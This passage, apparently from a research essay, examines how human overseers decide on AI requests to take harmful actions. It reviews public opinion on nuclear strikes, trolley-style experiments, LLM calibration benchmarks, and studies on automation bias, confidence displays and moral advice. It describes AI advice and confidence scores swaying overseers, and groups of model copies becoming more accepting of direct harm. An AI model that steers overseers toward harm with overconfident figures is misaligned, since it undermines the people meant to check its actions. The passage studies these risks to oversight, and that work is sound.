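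According to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017), 55.6% preferred the strike to the invasion at the lower toll and 47.7% at the higher one. The survey also asked whether people would support the president's decision to order the strike even if they would have preferred the invasion, a question closer to authorization. Just over 59% said they would at either toll.

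People in the missile experiments responded when the ratio changed from 1.25 to 5, but here a twentyfold increase in Iranian civilian deaths, from 100,000 to 2 million, had almost no effect. One reason is that both tolls were far above the number of soldiers at risk. Anyone who valued an Iranian civilian's life as highly as a soldier's would have rejected the strike at 100,000 deaths, so the extra 1.9 million could change the minds only of people who valued Iranian lives much less.

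Blame also played a part. Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) reports that a large majority of those who favoured the nuclear strike thought the Iranian people were partly responsible for the attack on the warship, because they had not overthrown their government. The people in Bob's field, by contrast, had done nothing to anyone. If an overseer sees the victims as enemies, an accurate death toll may do little to reduce approval.

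The result also depended on the choices available. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017) describes a version with a third option, a peace deal that would leave Iran's supreme leader in place as a spiritual figure without political power. Support for a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 people fell from 55.6% to 40.3%, and 41.1% chose the deal.

Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, repeated a key part of the survey with different questions. When they let people answer in their own words, most rejected both the invasion and the bombing, and proposed negotiation, withdrawal or air attacks on military targets, according to UMass Amherst. People who were first asked to think about law and ethics were also much less likely to approve the attack on the city. More than 80% agreed at least somewhat that civilians should never be the target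 of an attack.

The original respondents may still have answered honestly, despite both results. Their question gave them only two options. When an AI asks an overseer only to approve or refuse an action, the overseer may likewise approve something they would have argued against in an open discussion.

Handling many requests to harm people might also make overseers more accepting of such harm. In a related experiment by Carpenter and Montgomery, people were much more likely to call bombing civilians legal if they were asked after the Iran scenario rather than before it. However, one survey with one scenario is weak evidence that overseers would change in this way.

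More recent surveys suggest that support for such a strike is weaker than the 2015 figures imply. In 2024, Carpenter's research group asked US citizens and people with military training a version of the question, and a majority opposed a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. About half of those with military training said they would obey an order to launch one, and over a third said they would refuse. When the group repeated the question in 2025, the share who would obey had fallen by five percentage points (Carpenter, 2025, *US public opinion could tie Trump’s hands in war with Iran*).

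The United States has since fought an actual war with Iran. The Institute for Global Affairs' *How Americans View the Iran War* (2026) found that Americans were reluctant to put ground troops at risk and troubled by actions that would kill more Iranian civilians. Sagan and Valentino set these two concerns against each other, but the poll doesn't show which one Americans would put first if they had to choose.

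### Whether people do what they say

No lives were at stake in these experiments, so an officer with a real worker on the screen might not behave like someone filling in a survey. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) tested this with 192 students in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*. Each student entered a laboratory and saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. A very painful but nonlethal shock would hit the five mice in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine delivered no shocks, but the students didn't know that. Another 83 students only read about the situation and said what they would do.

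Students who imagined the choice were twice as likely to leave the single mouse alone as students who faced it. Bostyn and colleagues mention an earlier study with a similar result, in which people were more willing to hurt others for money when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical. Surveys could therefore underestimate how readily people approve harm.

The students in the laboratory had also judged ten ordinary sacrificial dilemmas a week or two earlier. Those judgments didn't predict who would press the button. But among students who pressed it, those who had favoured sacrificing the few in the dilemmas pressed it faster and reported less doubt and discomfort, according to the British Psychological Society's *Psychology’s favourite moral thought experiment doesn’t predict real-world behaviour*.

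Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) accepted the study's findings but rejected the conclusion that hypothetical dilemmas reveal little about real moral decisions. Evans and Brandt reanalysed the data, and Bostyn (2019) conceded in reply that the study was "far from conclusive". The comparison was also uneven, because participants judged how morally appropriate it would be to sacrifice someone in the ten dilemmas, while researchers recorded what people did in the laboratory, and people sometimes do things they consider wrong. Most people presumably also weigh a human life differently from a mouse's pain.

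A later project used people instead of mice. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports two studies in which 794 participants could let two people receive a real, painful electric shock or give it to a third person instead. According to the paper, answers to hypothetical dilemmas "moderately" predicted these choices, while Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". On either description, a survey would be a poor way to predict which officers will approve a harmful request.

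When participants faced the same choice a second time, about a third of them switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Some said that the person sitting alone had already been unlucky, or that they didn't want to be responsible for choosing a victim. An expected ratio doesn't account for these reasons. An officer who vented gas last month and lost a worker might refuse to do it again because the same crew would suffer again, even if the AI's figures were identical.

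The objection is weaker than it first appears when applied to the experiments on probability. Ryazanov and colleagues compared groups who read different versions, so they needed the difference between versions to hold in real life, but they didn't need to predict what any individual would do. Real overseers could be readier to act than survey respondents at every level of danger and still be much readier when the danger is certain than when it is 1%.

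The studies with real or apparent shocks can't confirm this, because none of them varied the number of victims while holding the expected ratio fixed, or varied the chance that the victims would be shocked. Researchers could use the same equipment to ask some participants whether to shock one person to spare two who would certainly be shocked, and others whether to shock one person to remove a 20% chance that ten people would be. If far fewer people gave the shock in the second case, that would show that the gap Ryazanov and colleagues found in hypothetical scenarios also occurs when someone actually gets hurt.

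## Measurements of how accurate AI probability estimates are

An officer who bases a life-or-death decision about a worker on an AI's estimate of "0.83%" needs some reason to think the AI's probabilities are accurate. The tests that could provide that reason vary the model, the kind of question and the method of getting a number, but they don't include an overseer or put anyone at risk.

### A calibration table and a Brier score

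In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved mathematics problems, all in geometric analysis, that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. The model stated a probability for each problem and then tried to solve them all. The table covers the 87 problems that proved to be clearly stated and still open.

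| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0 | 0% |

If the estimates were well calibrated, the average stated chance in each row would be close to the share of problems solved. The stated chances implied that about 54 open problems would be solved, but only nine were. The expected calibration error, which is the gap between the two columns averaged over all the problems, is 51 percentage points.

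The Brier score, which Friedman and colleagues used to grade officials, is the squared error of each separate forecast, averaged over all forecasts. For example, the eight problems with estimates in the 80s can each be treated as a forecast of 82.5%. Each of the three solved problems then adds (1 − 0.825)² = 0.03 and each of the five unsolved ones adds 0.825² = 0.68, so the average is (3 × 0.03 + 5 × 0.68) ÷ 8 = 0.44. Over all 87 problems the score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that the model would have scored by answering 50% every time.

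The model was better at ranking. When a solved and an unsolved problem were paired at random, the model had given the solved one the higher chance about 71% of the time. An officer could use estimates like these to decide which of ten faults to inspect first, but not to calculate an expected ratio.

Statisticians split the Brier score into parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

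Discrimination rewards a forecaster for giving different probabilities to events that happen at different rates. Uncertainty depends only on the events and is highest when they happen half the time. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which used language models to estimate success rates on cybersecurity tasks, GPT-5.1 scored 0.129, which is 0.006 for calibration error, minus 0.040 for discrimination, plus 0.163 for uncertainty. Most of that score reflects the tasks rather than the forecaster, so scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare.

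### Getting a number out of a model

The simplest method is to ask the model for a probability. Another is to look at how the model produces text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a word, part of a word or a digit, and researchers can read those probabilities if the developer exposes them. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies this to the first digit after "0." in a statement of confidence:

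confidence = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

P(d) is the probability of the digit d, and the 0.05 moves each digit to the middle of its band. If 8 and 9 each have a probability of 0.5, the result is 0.90. The formula can yield any number of decimals, although the model had only ten bands to choose from. The lowest possible result is 5%, when the probability of 0 is 1, so the formula could not produce the plant's 0.83%.

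A third method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes a version that first groups the answers by meaning, since two answers can say the same thing in different words. To produce 0.83% this way, the model would have to predict an explosion in about one of every 120 answers. That would measure how often the model writes "explosion", which may not match how often plants explode.

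These methods give different numbers for the same question. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama models. The token probabilities tended to be higher and were often slightly less well calibrated. One problem is that the models reasoned in writing before answering. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the token "C" is almost certain to follow, whether or not C is right.

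*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a model that gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 90, while a simple statistical readout of its internal activity was well calibrated. The paper also cites a finding by Kumaran that stated confidence predicts whether a model will submit an answer much better than it predicts whether the answer is right. If this is also true of requests to act, a high number from the plant's AI may partly reflect that it has already settled on venting.

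### Factual questions

AI models are commonly overconfident, but how much depends heavily on the model and the question. In a preregistered study of 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, Michael and colleagues found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. They also designed a test in which the true probabilities are known from American life tables. Given a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, models guessed the age at death and then estimated the chance that the guess was within a set number of years. For one year, their estimates averaged 34.2%, when the true figure was 9.6%. For 20 years, they were too cautious, averaging 80.5% when the true figure was 92.0%. Their confidence therefore rose much less than it should have as the range widened. Models trained to reason at length did much better overall, with an average calibration error of 3.7 points compared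 with 15 for the others.

Newer models can match a careful person on some tests. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Some questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day, could be answered only by someone who had been there. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores (lower is better), at 0.103, compared with 0.105 for a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 even though it was among Google's most recent models in the test, so a new model isn't necessarily well calibrated.

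GPT-5.6-sol was much more overconfident than Claude Fable 5 when the two had to find answers in documents, a task closer to an AI agent's work. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked 41 questions about a set of invented financial papers, three times each. When the models had only the relevant papers, GPT-5.6-sol gave every answer a confidence of at least 90, with an average of 98.5, but 83% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5's answers with a confidence of at least 90 averaged 94.5, and 95% were right. After Sánchez added irrelevant papers, Fable 5's figures were 93.5 and 89%. The automatic grader sometimes rejected correct answers over their form, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million", so the true overconfidence may be smaller. Even so, when a model gives nearly every answer a confidence of about 98, an overseer can't use those numbers to tell right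 answers from wrong ones.

### Forecasts of real events

The duty officer's question requires a forecast, and AI has become much better at forecasting very quickly. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. By July 2026, the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the same benchmark, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

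A second series of contests, which collects new human forecasts each season, shows the same trend. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap was 0.26 in summer 2026, far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

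The leading systems do more than put a question to a single chatbot. The top system on the Institute's benchmark, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models are about six months behind such systems.

*Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, objects that the Institute last collected human forecasts in 2024, from people working largely alone. It also points out that many benchmark questions come with a market price, which a model can copy. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters, had demonstrably beaten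 the price, so the result doesn't count against AI in particular. It suggests that high scores on those questions depend heavily on the price, and no market price exists for whether a given chemical plant will explode tonight.

Language models can improve an existing forecast even when they are less accurate on their own. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), the best model working alone scored 0.095 on 4,974 questions, where lower is better. An outside forecast scored 0.076, and a method that combined the two scored 0.073.

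The people an AI would replace or advise are seldom superforecasters. Friedman tested NATO-affiliated officials, who had an average score of 0.280. They answered different questions, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but an officer who distrusts an AI's forecast has to consider whether an unaided guess would be better.

### What models mean by "unlikely"

An accurate estimate can still mislead if the AI puts it into words. In August 2026, Petridis and colleagues tested 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", on their 19 models. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with people on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They differed most from people on "possible", and they read "unlikely" and "improbable" as more probable than people do.

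In human studies, the average probabilities people assign to "unlikely" and "likely" add up to 85%, compared with about 96% for the models. If the difference is split evenly between the two words, models read "unlikely" as about 21%, while people read it as 16%. Weak evidence suggests that the shift is larger for negative words. If models write these words in the same sense as they read them, an overseer who reads that an explosion is "unlikely" may think the risk is lower than the AI's estimate.

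Petridis and colleagues tested that link by giving each model a number, asking for a word to express it, and then separately asking what number the word meant. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for the best model, GPT-5.5, and 28 points for the worst, a small Llama model. Answering 50 every time would give an average error of about 25 points. Even an error of 4.5 points is more than five times the plant's 0.83%.

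### Why a good record may not cover the request

Average calibration is weak evidence of accuracy on very rare events. Suppose the true chance of an explosion is 0.83% for every fault. Over many faults, a model that always gives 0.83% will have a Brier score of 0.00823. A model that always gives 0.05% will score 0.00829, and one that always gives 2% will score 0.00837. All three scores are much better than a superforecaster's 0.081 because explosions are so rare. The three scores barely differ, but an officer who goes by expected value would refuse to vent at 0.05% and approve at 2%, and lives depend on that decision. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares each model with a forecast that ignores the question and gives only the average rate, which guards against misleadingly good scores.

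Calibration can also be worse on unfamiliar questions. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors*, one method that combined repeated answers had a calibration error of 17.6 points on the kind of data used in training and 30.5 points on other kinds. Forecasters with good overall records can still be badly calibrated on one topic. Alexander notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, by the end of the year, and it did. One surprise at 5% proves little, but repeated errors in the same direction show that their forecasts on this topic are biased.

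The plant's estimate is also conditional, since it gives the chance of an explosion if nobody vents. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the Institute expect gradual improvement.

Checking a conditional estimate is even harder, because if the officer vents, nobody will learn whether the plant would have exploded. If officers tend to approve venting when the estimate is high, the cases with known outcomes will mostly be those with low estimates. The AI could be perfectly calibrated on those cases and still have exaggerated the danger every time venting killed someone. The Institute's researchers are trying to avoid this problem by using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and see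 what follows. Plant operators could run similar tests in a simulator, but the results would be only as accurate as the simulator's model of an explosion.

Finally, an AI asks for permission to carry out the plan that came out best in its own assessment, so its estimate is subject to the optimizer's curse. A similar selection occurred with the mathematics problems, which the model chose because they looked solvable. Khaitan and colleagues found that it often mistook a plausible first step for a complete proof. Their results can't separate the effect of selection from overconfidence, both of which an overseer faces, because they had no comparison group of randomly picked problems.

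### How many digits an estimate can support

Models often round their probabilities, as people do. In the life-expectancy test, 91% of the probabilities from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% from reasoning models and 18% from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Token probabilities were almost never round, but their extra digits come from the method's arithmetic and don't indicate better evidence.

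A direct way to check an AI's estimate is to ask for it several times in different words and see how much the replies vary. Suppose the officer at the plant asks eight times and gets 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.6%, 0.8%, 0.83%, 1.2%, 1.5% and 2%. The average is 0.97%, with a standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points, so "about 1%" is a fair summary and the second decimal of any single reply is noise. Every reply is above the break-even point of 0.1%, so someone who maximizes expected value would vent on any of them. An officer with a threshold of 9 would approve on three of the eight replies and refuse on the other five.

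A model's answers to the same question can vary in ways that a single reply doesn't show. When Petridis and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 nano to explain its reading of "impossible", some answers were near zero, others were 50%, and at least one was 90%. For most models and words, asking for an explanation made the replies more consistent but didn't bring them closer to human readings.

Consistency is also a poor guide to accuracy. With the spread above, averaging about 3,200 replies would estimate the mean to within 0.01 of a percentage point, but would not remove any error that all the replies share. Asking models from other companies helps less than it seems to, because models tend to get the same questions right and wrong. Sánchez found this pattern in models from six companies, although its strength depended on how the answers were graded. Only outcomes can confirm the last digit of "0.83%",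 and distinguishing it from 0.84% by two standard errors would take more than three million faults that nobody vented.

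## Experiments in which an AI advises the person who decides

An AI's estimate matters only if it affects what the officer at the plant does. Experiments on AI advice measure how much it changes people's decisions. Most varied the advice, its source or how it expressed confidence, and few included a probability. No participant's decision could harm anyone, though some experiments asked participants to imagine that lives were at stake.

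### Whether to fire a missile

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave 135 people simulated control of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures of possible targets, four with an enemy symbol and four with an ally symbol, for about two-thirds of a second each. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with the answer, and the participant then answered again and chose whether to fire.

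The robot's opinions were random and included no figures. Participants didn't know the opinions were random, but the robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. When it agreed with people, they kept their answer 98.8% of the time. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification of the target in 58.3% of cases and their decision about firing in 61.9%. UC Merced's *Study* (2024), which also covers a second experiment with other robots, reports that people changed their minds in about two-thirds of cases even when the robot looked nothing like a human.

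People's first answers were right 72.1% of the time. After the robot disagreed, their accuracy fell to 53.8%, little better than chance. The robot disagreed in only half the rounds, so accuracy over all rounds would have been about 63%. People were more likely to abandon wrong answers than right ones, so the robot didn't completely override what they remembered. If they had abandoned both at the same rate, accuracy after a disagreement would have fallen to about 46%.

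These participants were not obviously careless. It makes sense to follow an adviser who is right more often than you are, and they could reasonably have guessed that a machine built to process images would be more accurate than they were. They couldn't look at the symbol again, and the researchers never told them whether they had been right. Their mistake was to assume that an untested machine was competent. People who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to defer to it, although they gave those ratings afterwards and may have been justifying what they had done. The experiments also had no human adviser, so they can't show whether people defer to a robot more than they would to a colleague.

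People who first identified the target as an ally were less likely to change either that identification or their decision about firing the missile than people who first identified it as an enemy. It was therefore harder for the robot to persuade someone to fire than to persuade them not to. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as a reluctance to kill, even in a simulation.

### Advice that people can check

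Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a related task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail, but they did not have to decide whether to shoot. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

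The experiment conveyed confidence in words, without numbers. Some recommendations came from an AI or analyst with "extensive testing and training" on such aircraft, and others from one that was still being tested and trained. People were more likely to change their answer when the source was well tested. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most.

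Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who had been to university and were no older than 25. The cadets switched answers nearly twice as often when the source was well tested (8.5% against 4.6%), but whether the source was an AI or a human hardly affected them. Neither testing nor the type of source significantly affected the comparison group, whose switching rate stayed between 11% and 12%. The cadets behaved more as an overseer should, because a record of testing is a good reason to trust advice from either a human or an AI.

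In the easier rounds, where all three features of the aircraft were visible, members of the public switched to wrong AI advice about 18% of the time and cadets about 8%, after adjustment for differences such as knowledge of AI and scores during practice. These rates seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a wrong first answer, because the number of rounds analysed is close to the total in which participants would have had AI advice. If people's first answers were right as often as during practice (52% of the time for the public and 77% for the cadets), then members of the public who first answered correctly switched to wrong advice about a third of the time, and cadets about a tenth of the time.

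Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not make them more willing to accept good advice. The same problem makes this finding hard to interpret too, because a cadet who was right from the start and kept the same answer after the AI agreed may have been counted as rejecting its advice.

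Even a third is well below the 58% of identifications that people reversed in the drone task, most likely because people in doubt about an aircraft could compare it with a guide, whereas the symbol in the drone task had disappeared permanently. The officer at the plant has a pressure gauge on the desk, so the aircraft task is the better comparison, as long as there is time to look at the gauge and its reading is relevant to the fault.

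Whether the officer checks the AI's advice may depend on how accurate the AI has been. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently very accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. An AI with a long record of accuracy may therefore get the least scrutiny, even when it is wrong.

### Parole decisions

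In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 Americans without legal expertise decided whether to grant parole to fictional candidates whose profiles drew on real criminal records. In real cases, refusing parole harms the candidate, and granting it can lead to harm to someone else. Participants judged some cases alone and others after reading "AI recommends to grant parole" or "AI recommends to deny parole". The AI gave no risk score, and half its recommendations were wrong.

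The researchers balanced the recommendations across the profiles, so anyone who ignored the AI would have agreed with it about 50% of the time. Participants agreed with it 58.9% of the time, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In the drone task, people's final answers matched the random robot's opinion about 79% of the time. The parole candidate's age, charge and past crimes stayed on the screen, so the lower agreement in that task again suggests that people rely less on advice when they still have other information to use. But the two tasks also differ in other ways, such as whether people had to commit to an answer before hearing the advice.

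In a third set of cases, a chart showed how biased the AI supposedly was against one ethnic group and which facts about the candidates contributed to the bias. The figures described the AI's fairness, not a candidate's chance of reoffending. Participants agreed with the AI 56.6% of the time, not significantly less often than without this warning.

Daish and colleagues report that the chart made decisions fairer. On average, the shares of Black and white candidates whom a participant refused parole differed by 27 percentage points without the AI, 19 with it and 14 with the chart. But participants judged 8 cases alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and smaller samples produce larger gaps by chance. Tossing a coin for every candidate would produce average gaps of about 27, 20 and 14 points. The researchers ran a simulation before the study and concluded that the unequal numbers of cases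 would not matter, but the reported gaps are so close to the coin-toss gaps that the improvement may not be real.

### Whether one should die for five

The advice in these tasks concerned facts, such as whether a target was an enemy. An AI that asks permission to vent gas also takes the moral position that the worker's death would be justified. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested moral advice with the footbridge version of the trolley dilemma, in which saving five people means pushing a stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path.

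Each of 1,269 people read advice that ChatGPT had written in December 2022, either for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Some read the full answer with its argument, and others read only the sentence stating the advice. The researchers told some people that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a "moral advisor". The table shows how many people then said it was right to push a stranger to save five others.

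| Source of the advice | Argument included | Advised to sacrifice one | Advised not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | no | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | no | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points. Neither the argument nor the source made a significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people in a dilemma welcome any advice that gets them out of it, then find reasons for having taken it. In support of this, people who followed the advice rated it as more plausible when they thought it came from ChatGPT, even though the wording was identical and they considered ChatGPT less of a moral authority.

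The study had no group without advice, so it can't show how much of the difference came from people the AI persuaded to push and how much from people it persuaded not to. In earlier research that the paper cites, most people thought it wrong to push the stranger. Here a large majority approved after a single sentence in favour, so the advice to sacrifice probably accounts for much of the difference.

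The result is also evidence that an AI doesn't need a calculation to persuade someone that a sacrifice is right. Everyone read in the dilemma that one person would die and five would live, but no one read a probability. Roughly three-quarters or a quarter of people approved of the sacrifice, depending on what the adviser recommended. Adding an argument to the recommendation had no detectable effect.

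But the study never varied the number of people saved, so it can't show that this number has no effect on approval. Ryazanov and colleagues did vary it, without any adviser, and approval rose steeply as the number increased. An experiment that compared the effects of the number saved and the AI's advice would have to vary both. Some participants could read that one death would save two people and others that it would save a hundred, with the AI recommending the sacrifice, advising against it or giving no advice. If the number saved affected approval much less when the AI gave advice, that would suggest that overseers rely on the AI to weigh lives as well as to estimate risks.

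By the time of the paper, ChatGPT recognized the dilemma and declined to take sides. An AI agent that stops to ask for approval can't do the same, because it asks only if it plans to vent. The officer can therefore infer what the AI favours even from a request that contains only neutral facts. If advice affects officers as strongly as it affected these participants, the choice between "0.83%" and "about 1%" may matter much less than the request itself.

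A request may also come from several AIs, since developers often have language models discuss a problem before one of them reports the answer. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models classic moral dilemmas. Each model rated the acceptability of the harmful action from 1 to 7, first alone and then after discussing the case with one or two copies of itself. No person made a decision in the study, and the models did not give probabilities.

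When a dilemma called for harming someone directly, as on the footbridge, groups of models found the harm more acceptable. The odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high as for a model on its own. All six models showed the shift, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, as when someone flips a switch that sends the trolley towards one person. Opening a valve is more like flipping a switch, so the finding gives little reason to expect a group of models to rate venting as more acceptable than one model would, though it would be more relevant to a request to shoot someone.

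Human groups also accept sacrifice more readily than individuals do, apparently because they pay more attention to the consequences. The models instead shifted because some gave less weight to moral rules and others became more impartial between strangers and people close to them. An officer who reads that three AI agents discussed the fault and agreed to recommend venting might count this as three opinions. If the agents are copies of one model, their agreement is closer to one opinion, and the discussion may have made them more accepting of harm.

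### Percentages beside the advice

Many AI systems show a percentage next to their advice. This is usually the chance that the advice is correct, not the chance of an accident. The plant's AI could give a 95% chance that venting is the best option and a 0.83% chance of an explosion. A hurried officer who sees both figures could easily mix them up and think an explosion was almost certain.

The probabilities an AI gives affect how readily people accept its advice. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. In the later stages, an AI suggested a diagnosis and gave a probability for each of the three categories. No patient's treatment depended on the answers. Clinicians trusted the AI more when its confidence was high,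 but they relied on it too much, which made their diagnoses less accurate. When its confidence was low, they agreed with it less and took longer.

A careful overseer should slow down over doubtful cases, but the clinicians may have taken longer partly because the images were harder, since the AI was presumably less sure about images that doctors also find difficult. The sample was also small, and every clinician went through the stages in the same order, so the effect of a display is hard to separate from practice or tiredness.

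The overreliance is more worrying, because an AI can be confident and wrong. A percentage helps an overseer only if it is lower when the advice is bad and the overseer can do better than the AI on those cases. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes an experiment by Zhang and others in which confidence scores led people to accept the AI's high-confidence recommendations more often than its low-confidence ones. Their decisions were no better overall, because they also struggled with the cases that were hard for the AI. The paper also cites work by Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that people's acceptance of advice depended more on the accuracy they had observed in the AI than on its stated confidence. At a plant where explosions are rare, an officer has little chance to observe the AI's accuracy, so its stated confidence may have more influence.

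An AI's confidence can also change how confident people are in their own judgments. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people used details such as age, job and education to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They did 40 cases alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again, and stated how confident they were each time. At worst, a participant missed a small bonus.

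The AI was right 80% of the time and showed an average confidence of 80%. While people worked with it, their confidence in their own answers moved closer to 80%, even though they stated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer to each case. On average, their confidence stayed closer to 80% after they stopped working with the AI. Their accuracy didn't change. They were right about 64% of the time on their own, so anyone whose confidence rose towards 80% was becoming overconfident.

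Telling people after each case whether they had been right weakened the effect, and with that feedback there was no clear sign that it lasted. The officer at the plant gets very little such feedback, so months of confident messages from an AI could make the officer more confident in judging faults in general, but no more accurate. The effect on approvals is harder to predict. A more confident officer might trust a first impression and stop consulting the AI, or might approve sooner when the AI agrees with that impression.

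### Finer marks and hedged words

An AI could show which parts of its answer are doubtful if one percentage for the whole answer is too crude. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* tested this with 192 people, who used an AI's answers, half of which were wrong, to decide eight difficult medical questions. Nobody's health was at risk. One group saw no uncertainty estimates, a second saw a single percentage for the whole answer, a third saw a percentage for each reasoning step, and a fourth saw every word shaded by the model's uncertainty when producing it, with the exact percentage available on request.

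People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67% of the time for those who saw no uncertainty. Percentages for each step didn't change agreement but reduced checking. People clicked a link to a source on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web on 25%, down from 34%. One participant explained that the AI seemed to have summarized all the key information. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, with no significant differences.

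These displays differed in format (a bar, a diagram and coloured text) and in how they got percentages from the model, as well as in how finely they divided the answer. The rise in agreement was barely statistically significant in a study that tested many outcomes, so it could be due to chance. The fall in checking is more convincing because it appears in both people's own accounts and their recorded clicks. A display that breaks a risk into parts can make it seem that someone has already carried out an inspection. At the plant, an officer who sees separate percentages for the valve, the gauge and the temperature might be less inclined to send an engineer to look.

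The single percentage for the whole answer is the display most like "0.83%". It had no significant effect on agreement, clicks or searches, and made people slightly less confident in their own answers. This is mild evidence against the fear that showing any number will make people stop thinking. The study doesn't show whether decimals matter because, unlike some of the experiments on AI recommendations to consumers, it didn't compare exact with rounded percentages.

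Words of doubt, by contrast, can put people off good advice as much as bad. In *Referential Uncertainty*, 210 people read exchanges in which a person told an AI which puzzle piece to place but could not see what the AI then did. Participants said whether they would accept each move. They saw no percentages from the AI, and the worst outcome was a misplaced puzzle piece.

| What the AI's message contained | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
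|---|---|---|
| Its usual brief reply | 79% | 78% |
| A precise description of the piece as well | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with doubt expressed on about half the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with doubt expressed when the model was unsure | 60% | 50% |

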